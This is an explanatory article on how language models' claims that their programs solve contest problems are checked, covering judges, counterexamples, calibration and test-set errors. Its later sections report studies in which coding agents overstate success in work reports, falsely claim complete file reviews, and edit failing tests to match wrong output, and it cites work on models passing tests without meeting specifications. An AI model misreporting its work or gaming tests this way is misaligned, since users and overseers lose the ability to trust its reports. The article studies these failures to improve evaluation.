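# Checking language models' claims that their programs solve competition programming problems

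## How contest solutions are judged and what counts as correct

In competitive programming, people write short programs within a time limit to solve precisely worded problems. An automatic system, the official judge, runs each program on test inputs and decides whether it counts as a solution. School competitions such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, university contests, and websites such as Codeforces all work this way. Large language models now attempt the same problems. A model that answers one makes a correctness claim, because it presents its program as a solution. The answer may include a statement that the program works or a confidence figure, or it may contain only the code.

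People check a model's claim that its program solves a problem by running hidden tests, asking experts or students to read the code, having other models criticise it, entering it in a live contest, or demanding a proof that a computer can verify. All of these checks are meant to establish whether the program does what the problem statement requires on every input the statement allows.

### From problem statement to verdict

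A problem statement describes a task, the input and output formats, and the constraints, which limit what the input may contain. It also sets time and memory limits, and normally includes a few sample cases with their answers. For example, suppose there is an unlimited supply of coins of value 1, 3 and 4. The program must read an amount between 1 and 100,000 and print the smallest number of coins that add up to it exactly, within one second. In the sample case, the input is 5 and the output is 2, because 4 + 1 = 5.

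Constraints can be structural as well as numerical. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for an ordering of the points of a network in which every arrow runs from an earlier point to a later one. No such ordering exists if the arrows form a loop, so the problem statement rules out loops, and an input with a loop is illegal. A program may do anything on an illegal input and still be correct. Contest organisers therefore write a validator, a program that checks whether an input obeys the constraints.

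The judge runs each program on hidden tests, which are inputs the program's author does not see. Wang and colleagues note that Codeforces and similar platforms do not publish their tests, so researchers who want to grade models on those platforms' problems often have to create their own.

Under the formal Codeforces rules, which the site's founder MikeMirzayanov posted in 2012, the judge compiles a program and runs it on one test after another. The program passes a test if it ends normally, stays within the time and memory limits on that test, and prints the correct answer.

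Many problems have a single correct output, a string of numbers or words, and the judge only has to compare the program's output with it. Others have several valid answers. If the coin problem asked for the coins themselves, an amount of 9 could be 4 + 4 + 1 or 3 + 3 + 3, and the judge would have to accept both. Problems like this need a checker, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 39 problems of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO). A plain comparison was enough for 33 of them, and the other six needed custom checkers. One of these checkers replays the swaps the program printed, compares their number with the limit, and examines the resulting string.

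The judge then returns a verdict. The common ones are these:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accepted | The program passed every test |
| Wrong answer | The program finished within the limits, but its output was not acceptable |
| Time limit exceeded | The program was still running when its time on a test ran out |
| Memory limit exceeded | The program tried to use more memory than the problem allows |
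| Runtime error | The program crashed, for instance by dividing by zero |
| Compile error | The compiler rejected the source code, so the program never ran |

This feedback gives little detail. On Codeforces it may be only "Wrong answer on test 5", an example from *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025). Deng and colleagues point out that the type of failure a judge reports depends on the first test the program failed, and the program may have other faults. Some contests also limit or penalize repeated submissions. The Central European Olympiad in Informatics (CEOI) 2024 rules allow at most 50 submissions per task, and the 2012 Codeforces rules deduct 50 points from a problem's value for each earlier attempt.

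### Correct programs and plausible programs

A correct program gives a valid output within the time and memory limits on every input that the problem statement allows. A plausible program looks right to a reader, or passes the checks tried so far, whether or not it is correct. Plausibility depends on the evidence available, so an unchanged program can stop being plausible when it fails a new check.

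The coin problem has a plausible wrong solution, a greedy program that always takes the largest coin that still fits, then repeats with what is left. Most people pay this way, and it works with ordinary money. Kozen and Zaks (1991), in *Optimal Bounds for the Change-Making Problem*, note that the greedy method always uses the fewest coins with the American denominations 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100, but fails with, for example, the system 1, 3, 4.

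| Amount | Greedy payment | Coins used | Fewest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 + 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 + 1 + 1 | 3 | 2 (3 + 3) |
| 7 | 4 + 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 + 4 | 2 | 2 |

The greedy program also gives the right answer for the amounts 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it passes the sample case. The amount 6 is a counterexample, which is a legal input on which a program gives a wrong answer, crashes or exceeds a limit.

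Suppose a reviewer picks two different amounts from 1 to 8 at random and works out the right answers by hand. Only one of the eight amounts reveals the bug. Of the 28 possible pairs, 21 leave that amount out, so the reviewer misses the bug 75% of the time. Even a reviewer who tried seven amounts at random would miss it one time in eight.

This bug is fairly easy to find. It recurs at 10, 14, 18 and every fourth amount after that, so ten random amounts from the full range would all miss it only about 6% of the time. Other bugs affect a far smaller share of inputs. Deng and colleagues describe a program for a USACO problem about building an array to satisfy given minimums and maximums. Its author used zero to mean "no minimum recorded here", although zero was also a legal minimum. The program earned full marks on the official tests, but it fails on a 14-byte input.

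A program can also fail because it is too slow, even if its logic is sound. A second attempt at the coin problem lists every sequence of coins that adds up to the amount and keeps the shortest. For an amount of 8 there are 25 sequences, and the program finishes at once. For an amount of 100 there are about 4 × 10²⁰, and a computer that examined a billion of them per second would need about 13,000 years. The verdict is "time limit exceeded", and by the definition above the program is incorrect. A reader who checks the reasoning line by line may find no error and approve the program, because the fault lies in how the work grows with the input.

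A third program is correct. It works upwards from 1 and stores the fewest coins needed for each amount. The last coin in any payment must be a 1, a 3 or a 4, so the fewest coins for an amount n is one more than the smallest of the stored results for n − 1, n − 3 and n − 4 (ignoring negative amounts and counting zero coins for an amount of zero). The program needs at most three look-ups per amount, or 300,000 for the largest input, which takes well under a second.

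Whether these programs are correct depends on the constraints. The greedy program would have been correct if the statement had capped the amount at 5, and the program that lists every sequence would have been correct with a cap of 8. Because of the time limit, correctness also depends on the computer that runs the program. Deng and colleagues judged their accepted programs several times to catch any whose verdict changed with small variations in running time.

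An otherwise good program can contain slow code. Deng and colleagues report another case, in which a program solved a geometric counting problem about cows efficiently but then ran an unnecessary loop whose length was the square of the size of the largest group of identical cows. It passed the official tests, but an input with 200,000 identical cows makes the loop run for 40 billion steps, which exceeds the time limit.

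### Hacks, and what a passed test is worth

Codeforces made finding counterexamples part of the contest. Under the 2012 rules, a contestant whose program has passed the preliminary tests may lock that problem, giving up the right to resubmit. The contestant can then read solutions by others in the same virtual room of about 40 people and submit a "hack", an input meant to make one of those solutions fail. The system first runs the validator on the input and ignores the attempt if the input is illegal. Otherwise it runs the target program. The contestant gains 100 points for a successful hack and loses 50 for an unsuccessful one.

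Codeforces originally made its preliminary tests weak by design. Its 2010 announcement of the format described a set of usually two to ten "pretests" that typically left out the largest inputs and the awkward special cases. Passing them showed only that a solution was "quite reasonable". After the contest, the judge ran the surviving programs on the full set of tests, and some failed. Practice seems to have changed since then. Um_nik, who has prepared problems for the site, wrote that his coordinator told him the pretests should be equal to the final tests.

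A successful hack proves that a program is incorrect, however many tests it passed before, because a correct program must handle every legal input. A failed hack shows only that the program handles the input that was tried, and the person attempting the hack may have missed a bug. Yang and colleagues gave two strong Codeforces contestants programs that had already failed official tests, on a sample of 20 problems, and asked for an input that would expose each fault. The contestants succeeded for 93.3% of the programs. Even experts who know that a bug exists therefore fail to trigger it about one time in fifteen, and a failed hack is even weaker evidence of correctness when nobody knows beforehand whether the program has a bug.

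The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) gave the classic statement of this asymmetry in *Notes on Structured Programming*, where he wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible set of tests therefore covers a negligible fraction of the cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones.

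The slogan isn't literally true when the set of legal inputs is small. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that trying every input is then a proof. If amounts in the coin problem were capped at 8, eight tests would show whether a solution is correct. Even with the cap at 100,000, a patient tester could check every amount against trusted answers. But nobody could try every possible input for a problem that takes a list of 200,000 numbers.

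A theorem can also make a finite number of tests enough to prove a method correct. Kozen and Zaks proved that if the greedy method fails for some set of coins, the smallest amount on which it fails is greater than the third-smallest coin plus one, and less than the sum of the two largest coins. For the coins 1, 3 and 4, that amount must be greater than 5 and less than 7, so only 6 needs checking. If the greedy method had paid 6 with two coins, that one result would have proved it correct for every amount. For the larger system 1, 2, 4, 8, 10, 16, the theorem leaves 20 amounts to check, where an earlier result had required 385.

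I think it matters where the force of that one test comes from.

It comes from the theorem, which applies only to programs that follow the greedy method, and somebody has to read the code to know that this one does. Dijkstra drew the same conclusion about his multiplier, arguing that a convincing demonstration of its correctness has to use its internal structure and can't treat it as a black box.

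### Four outcomes and the rates that describe them

Any check on a program, whether a test suite, a human reader or another model, ends in acceptance or rejection. The program itself is either correct or incorrect. That gives four outcomes, with a letter here for the number of programs in each:

| | Check accepts | Check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct program** | A: rightly accepted | B: false rejection |
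| **Incorrect program** | C: false acceptance | D: rightly rejected |

Four rates follow from these counts:

- The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect programs that the check accepts, C / (C + D).
- The false rejection rate is the share of correct programs that the check rejects, B / (A + B).
- The base rate is the share of programs that are correct before anyone applies the check, (A + B) / (A + B + C + D).
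- The precision of acceptance is the share of accepted programs that are correct, A / (A + C).

The reviewer who tries two amounts from 1 to 8 has a false acceptance rate of 75% on copies of the greedy program. The same reviewer's false rejection rate is zero if the hand-worked answers are right, since a correct program passes any legal test. Precision cannot be calculated from these two rates alone because it also depends on the base rate, the share of programs in the pile that are correct. As the base rate falls, a larger share of the accepted programs are wrong.

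Filling in the table requires knowing which programs are correct, and studies of contest code usually rely on the official verdict. That verdict comes from a finite set of tests and can be wrong, as the cow program and the 14-byte input show. Deng and colleagues therefore count an officially accepted program as incorrect if a validated counterexample breaks it. The tests themselves can also be faulty. Wang and colleagues mention an incorrect test in Problem J of the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, the main university contest, and note that bad tests can cause both false acceptances and false rejections.

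The term "false positive" has opposite meanings in work on judging and in code review. In judging, a positive result means the program was accepted, so a false positive is a wrong program that passed. Deng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use the term this way. In code review, a positive result means a bug was found, so a false positive is a false alarm, a reported bug that does not exist. A tool with "a low false positive rate" may therefore be one that seldom accepts wrong programs or one that seldom reports nonexistent bugs, and a tool that does better on one measure often does worse on the other.

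A false alarm is a report of a bug that does not exist, so it also differs from a false rejection, the rejection of a correct program. A reviewer who rejects a correct program because of an imaginary bug makes both mistakes, but a reviewer can also reject a broken program for a false reason. Deng and colleagues had three competitive programmers audit 400 diagnoses written by their judging model, Arbiter. Of these, 37 reported a bug in a program with full official marks, and no valid counterexample supported the report. Four others gave the wrong type of failure. A score based only on whether the model accepted or rejected each program would count the 37 as errors and could give full credit for the four.

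## What a model's own claim of correctness is worth

The check that takes the least effort is to accept the model's own claim that its program is correct. The claim may be a statement that the program works or a confidence figure, such as 90%. Submitting the code is also a claim if the model could have kept testing or reported that it had no solution.

Hidden tests can score each of these. An explicit statement is a yes-or-no check, so the four outcomes and the rates described above apply to it. Only the verdict is scored, not the justification, because a wrong program can come with a confident justification, as Olympiad medallists found when they read failed solutions.

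Submitting a program also counts as accepting it, but there are often no withheld programs to compare it with. A model that submits a program for every problem accepts all its incorrect programs, so its false acceptance rate is 100% and the precision of its acceptances equals the base rate of correct programs. Submission is evidence of correctness only if the model withholds incorrect programs more often than correct ones.

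A confidence figure gives more detail than a yes-or-no claim. A supervisor could accept every program the model rates above, say, 80%, but researchers usually score the numbers themselves. They check whether the numbers match how often the model is right, and whether correct programs get higher numbers than incorrect ones. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Calibration and the Brier score

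Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the observed frequency of being right. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros et al., 2024) gives the example of a weather forecaster. If it rains on 70% of the days when the forecaster predicts a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated at that confidence level.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, states 90% confidence in each, and gets 70 right. The Brier score counts a correct program as 1 and an incorrect one as 0, then averages the squared differences between these outcomes and the stated confidences. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Each correct program adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each incorrect one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25. If the stated confidence had been 70% for every program, the score would have been (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100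 = 0.21.

So the claim of 90% scores worse than repeating the base rate. Repeating a base rate of p scores p(1 − p), which researchers use as a reference. The skill score is the fraction by which a model improves on that reference, here (0.21 − 0.25) / 0.21, or about −0.19.

The model that assigns every program a 70% chance of being correct is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help in choosing which programs to trust. A third model also gets 70 programs right in total, but it assigns 90% to 60 of the programs, of which 54 are correct, and 40% to the other 40, of which 16 are correct.

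| Stated confidence | Brier score | Calibration error | Skill score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 100 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.19 | 0.50 |
| 70% for all 100 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 60, 40% for 40 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.79 |

The expected calibration error, or calibration error for short, is the average gap between stated confidence and success rate across groups of programs with similar stated confidence. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct program has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

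### Stated confidence on code

Researchers asked models about their own knowledge before asking them about their code. Kadavath and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), introduced P(IK), the "probability that I know". They found that models can predict which questions they will answer correctly, according to *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026).

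The early results on code were less encouraging. Spiess and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2 on writing short functions, completing lines and repairing bugs. They measured confidence either from the probabilities the model assigned to its output as it wrote, or by showing it the code again and asking for a numerical confidence rating or a true-or-false answer, whose probability they used. Without adjustment, almost none of these measures beat the base rate, and the best skill score was about 0.05. When GPT-3.5 rated its confidence in its own functions with a number, it scored 0.28 and 0.24 on two sets of problems, worse than the base-rate scores of 0.23 and 0.20.

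Spiess and colleagues then rescaled the figures by fitting a curve to programs whose outcomes they already knew. The average calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.03, but GPT-3.5's stated confidence still had a skill score between −0.09 and 0.02 on all five datasets. The rescaling had mostly moved its numbers towards the base rate, because they held little information about which programs were correct. The probability of "true" had rescaled skill scores of 0.14 and 0.11 on the two sets of functions, so it held some information that the stated confidence did not.

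These were old models and mostly easy tasks. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) used 235 problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics and the ICPC World Finals. In its self-recognition task, each of twelve models judged whether its own program was correct, and AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.84. ChatGPT-4o-latest had the highest AUROC but solved only 1.18% of problems on a first attempt, while o4-mini, which solved the most at 15.85%, had an AUROC of only 0.63.

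At such a low base rate, even an AUROC of 0.84 can leave most of the accepted programs incorrect. The benchmark has five answers per problem, or 1,175 per model, and ChatGPT-4o-latest's pass rates imply that about 16 of its answers were correct. If a supervisor chose a confidence threshold that accepted 80% of the correct programs and 20% of the incorrect ones, about 13 correct programs and 232 incorrect ones would get through, so roughly 5% of the accepted programs would work.

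More recent results on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, show how the base rate also affects calibration. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports results for a model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers. The model solved 40% of the problems in one edition of LiveCodeBench, with a calibration error of 0.36. On an easier set of short functions, it solved 85%, with a calibration error of 0.09. A model that expressed about the same high confidence on both sets would produce this pattern. Training aimed at calibration cut the error on the contest problems to 0.15, but accuracy stayed around 40%.

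Even on the same kind of problem, models differ a good deal in how well their stated confidence separates correct programs from incorrect ones. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports AUROC between 0.59 and 0.79 for the stated confidence of four models on LiveCodeBench. An alternative that doesn't rely on stated confidence is to sample ten programs for each problem and measure how similar they are. This gave an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.80, but it takes ten times as much compute as generating one program.

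Models are also overconfident before they attempt a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 Python tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

Kaddour and colleagues ran the comparison with coding agents, which are models that can read files, run commands and revise their work over many steps. The agents attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. Hidden tests determined whether each attempt succeeded. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each patch and estimated the probability that it was correct. The last column below gives the reference score, p(1 − p), where p is the share of tasks solved.

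| Model | Tasks solved | Average confidence | Brier score | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.36 | 0.20 |

All three did worse than a reviewer who ignored the patch and always gave the solve rate as the probability of success. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving a probability lowered the Brier scores to 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, but each was still worse than that baseline. Asking several models doesn't fix the problem either. Before any work began, the three models made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

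Newer models have replaced these three, and 100 tasks is a small sample. Still, the gaps of 34 to 55 percentage points between confidence and success are far too large to be due to chance.

### Reports of success compared with the record

People who use coding agents mostly see a final written report with no percentage in it. Several studies from 2026 compare such reports with the record of what the agent did. They use ordinary software tasks, so their findings are more relevant to how agents make claims than to contest programs.

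Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support. Of 339 claims that agents took back after a user objected, 69.3% had overstated the success of the task. In one case, an agent said it had fixed a database's setup, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors because the agent's new routine discarded every command it was supposed to run.

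Given the 37% figure, a supervisor who reads "all tests pass" should look for the test run. The figure isn't a false acceptance rate, because a report can misdescribe how an agent tested a correct program or accurately describe every check of a broken one.

Admissions of failure seem much more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compared final reports with the recorded actions, files and feedback. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 such admissions, the true rate of contradiction among them could still be as high as about 13%. In four of the contradicted reports, the agent said that the code worked or that it had verified it, although the final version had never run.

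An agent's report of failure is more reliable than its claim of success, because an agent that has noticed a failure has evidence of it, but an agent may claim success only because it saw no error. A reported failure is therefore usually worth acting on at once, while a supervisor still needs to check a reported success.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied a simpler claim, that the agent had done the work at all. They asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, and counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed that its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap.

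The agents covered every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409. A claim of a complete review was therefore true at most 47% of the time, and that assumes all 366 complete runs ended with one. Agents that made the false claim also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that covered every file.

How an agent misleads depends on the model. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, but it falsely claimed full coverage in 59% of its incomplete runs. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in under 10% of its incomplete runs, but didn't mention the gap in 66%. Developers have begun to track the problem. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards (safety reports) for the Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours in coding.

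### Checks planned, checks run and independent evaluation

An agent has often tested a program before submitting it. When judging the submission, it helps to separate the checks the agent planned, the checks it ran, and an evaluation it had no part in. Suppose an agent has written the greedy coin program from the previous section and plans to compare it with an exhaustive search on amounts up to 1,000. It runs the comparison only up to 5, sees no differences, and submits. The comparison it ran missed a bug that the planned one would have caught and that a hidden test with the amount 6 will catch.

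Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune used this distinction in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of finite element analysis, which is a numerical method for calculating how structures deform under load. They gave six models 17 programming tasks and let them run and revise their code in two agent systems. A separate evaluation then compared each submitted program with a reference program on a preset list of inputs, much as an official judge would.

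Of the 1,020 runs, 926 ended in a submission, and 249 of the submitted programs failed the evaluation. About 73% of submissions therefore passed, though the agents could test as much as their budget allowed. One system accepted a submission only if the agent's most recent code run had finished without an error, and 146 of its 501 submissions were still wrong.

Hamdi and colleagues used language models to sort the 249 failures by what had gone wrong with the agent's own checking. A failure could fall into more than one category.

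| Weakness in the agent's own checks | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of test case | 73.1% | Tested a solver only on a perfect cube; it failed on a distorted shape |
| Checks too general to prove the numbers right | 70.3% | Took the symmetry of a matrix as confirmation |
| Test and program shared an error | 28.5% | Misread a material parameter in both |
| Agent explained away or edited a failing test | 12.0% | Replaced a correct expected value with one that matched the wrong output |
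| Agent changed the code after testing | 6.0% | Submitted an untested revision |
| Pass mark too loose | 4.4% | Allowed an error larger than the expected answer |

A shared error is the hardest of these for the agent to notice, because more testing of the same kind won't reveal it. If the agent in the coin example had written its "exhaustive" search with the same greedy assumption, the two programs would have given the same answer for every amount. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini found in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) that models can also pass tests without meeting the specification.

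The table covers only failed submissions. Agents whose programs were correct may have tested just as narrowly and been lucky, so the percentages don't show how well weak testing predicts failure. The sorting also required judgement. Three models independently labelled each of the 249 cases, and they agreed completely on only 104.

Writing a correct program and writing a good test for it appear to be different skills. In a separate part of the study, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the most correct programs, succeeding 87.1% of the time without running any code, but only 49.9% of its tests accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra did best on tests, with 82.6% meeting that standard. When Hamdi and colleagues had one of these models write the code and the other test it without seeing the source, only 16 of 170 submissions (about 9%) failed, compared with 27% for the agents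 that checked their own work. However, the pair were stronger models than most of those agents, so the improvement can't all be attributed to separating the roles.

### Information beyond the difficulty of the problem

A model can score well at judging its own programs without examining them, just by estimating how hard each problem is. Suppose it writes 100 programs for easy problems and gets 90 right, then writes 100 for hard problems and gets 10 right. It gives every easy program a 90% chance of being correct and every hard one a 10% chance. Its calibration is perfect, its AUROC is 0.90, and its skill score is 0.64, which would beat every result on code mentioned above. But its estimates can't identify which ten of the easy programs are wrong, because all 100 get the same estimate.

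*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) makes the same distinction between confidence as a sign that a particular answer is right and confidence as a sign of how hard the problem is for solvers in general. Both are useful. A supervisor can use an estimate of difficulty to decide where to spend reviewing time, but it can't replace the review.

Some models' self-assessments are no better than a crude guess at difficulty. In *Humanity's Last Code Exam*, o4-mini solved 25.21% of the ICPC problems and 6.48% of the Olympiad problems. Simply rating every ICPC program as more likely to be correct than every Olympiad program would give an AUROC of about 0.65 on o4-mini's answers, while the model's own judgement scored 0.63. The same rule gives about 0.63 for ChatGPT-4o-latest, but that model's own judgement scored 0.84, so it reflected more than which contest a problem came from.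 The model may have estimated difficulty more finely or detected real faults in the code.

Kaddour and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because they also asked for estimates before any code existed. At that point the agent could read the task and the project but had no patch to judge, so its estimate could reflect only the difficulty of the task and the general ability of the model. Estimates made after reading the patch separated successes from failures slightly less well for all three models. AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own, but there is no sign that reading the patch helped. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes the reviewing agent more confident and distracts it from how hard the task is.

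*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for other ratings. Twelve models answered questions from 38 kinds of task, including programming, and then rated themselves from 1 to 10 on several scales. Ratings of effort and ability often predicted failure better than ratings of confidence did. On tasks that needed a lot of reasoning, the most useful rating was effort, which is close to a report of how difficult the problem was.

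A cleaner test would have a model write ten programs for one problem and then rate each of them. Difficulty would be the same for all ten, so the model could identify the correct ones only from the programs themselves. A model faces much the same task when it judges programs of unknown quality by other authors.

Models may be better at finding evidence that a program is wrong when they are told to look for it. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' examples, a patch was supposed to make a library catalogue return an extra field. The ordinary reviewer judged the one-line change sensible and put its confidence in the patch at 85%. The reviewer instructed to find bugs traced the code further, found that a later step would drop the field, and put its confidence at 25%. The patch failed. Across all the tasks, the instruction lowered Claude's confidence by 16 points on failed patches and 8 points on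 successful ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5, though the difference between failed and successful patches was not statistically significant for either model. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by 12 points on failed patches and 11 on successful ones, so the instruction made it more cautious but no better at telling them apart.

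## Programs that pass the tests and are still wrong

Most of the confidence studies described above used hidden tests to decide which programs were correct. When a contest's own tests are private, researchers use substitutes. Several groups have measured how often these substitutes wrongly accept or reject a program, and the early studies found high error rates.

### AlphaCode's inspection of accepted programs

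AlphaCode, a 2022 DeepMind system, generated up to a million programs for each contest problem. It discarded the roughly 99% that failed the sample cases, grouped the rest by how they behaved, and submitted at most ten. Its developers wanted to score it without entering a contest after every change, so they needed problems with reliable tests.

In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) examined three datasets: APPS, which holds 10,000 programming problems; HumanEval, a set of short Python functions; and CodeContests, which they built themselves and whose evaluation problems come from Codeforces. From each dataset, they randomly picked 50 problems that their one-billion-parameter model had solved according to the tests, and read one accepted program for each problem.

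| Dataset | Tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | Not measured (few time limits) |
| CodeContests, before extra tests | 12 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, as released | 204 | 4% | 46% |

The 60% for APPS means that 60% of the programs the tests accepted were incorrect, so the precision of acceptance was only 40%. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of incorrect programs that the tests accept, was probably far lower. Suppose a model writes a million programs for a problem, 10 of them are correct, and the tests wrongly accept one incorrect program in 50,000. The tests then accept the 10 correct programs and about 20 incorrect ones. Two thirds of the accepted programs are wrong, although the false acceptance rate is only 0.002%.

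Drawing more programs also increases the number of problems for which the only program that passes is a wrong one that got through by luck. Li and colleagues drew a million programs per problem for CodeContests, 10,000 for APPS and 200 for HumanEval, so the 4% for CodeContests was measured under the most demanding conditions of the three.

The original CodeContests tests were limited partly because Codeforces does not show the full text of a test longer than about 400 characters. Li and colleagues made more tests by flipping bits in existing inputs, raising or lowering integers, and swapping or changing characters in strings. They ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 printed the same output. They stopped at 200 new tests or ten hours of CPU time per problem. They also dropped evaluation problems with fewer than five hidden or generated tests, and problems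 whose tests all had the same answer, since a program that always prints that answer could pass.

These extra tests caught most of the programs that gave wrong answers, but not the slow ones. Programs that gave right answers but ran too slowly made up 26% of the accepted sample before the extra tests and 42% after. A correct program, as defined here, must also meet the time limit, so 23 of the 50 programs that CodeContests accepted were incorrect. The 4% includes only two of them. The extra tests probably missed slow programs because small changes to a short input produce another short input. A slow program fails only on a large input, such as a list of 200,000 numbers, and Codeforces doesn't display those.

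Li and colleagues cited these faults as one reason for also submitting AlphaCode's programs to Codeforces. The official judge had the large tests and could handle problems with several valid outputs, which their own dataset handled poorly. Submitting to Codeforces also let them compare AlphaCode with people. AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% in simulated entries to ten contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants.

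### Correct programs that fail the tests

Reading accepted programs can't reveal tests that reject correct ones, because a correct program that fails never enters the sample. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) came across this error in *Large Language Monkeys*, while drawing up to 10,000 programs per problem from fairly weak models to see how often at least one would work. They ran the known correct solutions listed in CodeContests on the dataset's own tests. For 35 of the 122 test problems with Python solutions, the tests rejected at least one of these solutions.

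That is 29% of the problems. The false rejection rate could be much lower, because one failing solution was enough to put a problem on the list.

Brown and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. One is that some problems allow several valid outputs, as the coin problem would if it asked for the coins themselves, but the tests accept only one.

The other cause is illegal input, produced by altering existing tests. Suppose an original coin test has the amount 1 and the software lowers it to 0, although the problem statement guarantees at least 1. Thirty correct solutions might all print 0 anyway, so the altered input passes the agreement check and 0 becomes the expected output. Their agreement is decent evidence that the answer is right, but little evidence that the input is legal. Another correct program may crash on an amount of 0, which it never had to handle, and the dataset then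 marks it as wrong.

Some tests accept only one output even when a problem has several correct ones. Brown and colleagues describe a model that submits many programs to such a test as "rolling the dice", because it has to find a correct program that also happens to print the expected output.

Wang and colleagues later measured both errors across the whole dataset while building *CodeContests+*. They wrote validators for the problems with a language model's help and ran them on all 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, of which only 67.1% were legal. They also collected 1.72 million submissions by human contestants, up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect for each of 10,166 problems, and ran them on the tests. On more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs, so a model would rarely score on those problems even if its programs were correct.

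The same tests also rejected at least 90% of the incorrect programs, so they would look good on the false acceptance rate alone, which is zero for any tests that reject everything. Comparing test sets therefore requires the false rejection rate too, but AlphaCode's inspection could only provide evidence about wrong acceptances. Most of the unusable problems were probably in the training part of CodeContests, which holds 98% of its problems, so they don't contradict the 4% that Li and colleagues found in the evaluation part.

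### Building better tests

Contest organisers avoid these faults by writing a validator, an input generator, and a checker where a problem needs one. Later projects have asked language models to write the same three programs.

The validator comes first, because everything else depends on legal inputs. In *CodeContests+*, a model reads the problem statement, lists the constraints and writes a program that checks whether an input meets them. Wang and colleagues then run this validator on the sample inputs, which are legal by definition. If it rejects one, the model has to fix the validator. The samples can't expose a missing constraint, though, and Wang and colleagues say they have no automatic way to catch one.

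*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by also testing the validator on illegal inputs. A language model writes 10 legal inputs and 30 barely illegal ones, such as an amount of 100,001 in the coin problem. It also writes three candidate validators, and the one that classifies the most inputs correctly is kept. The same model writes both the inputs and the validators, so it could miss the same constraint in both.

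In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) go further and have a model attack the finished validator over several rounds, trying to make it accept an illegal input or reject an unusual but legal one. Each successful attack leads to a repair. People had to intervene on fewer than 5% of problems, mostly hard ones where checking the constraint is itself a difficult computation. For example, the input might have to be a network with a route that visits every point exactly once, and finding such a route can take a very long time.

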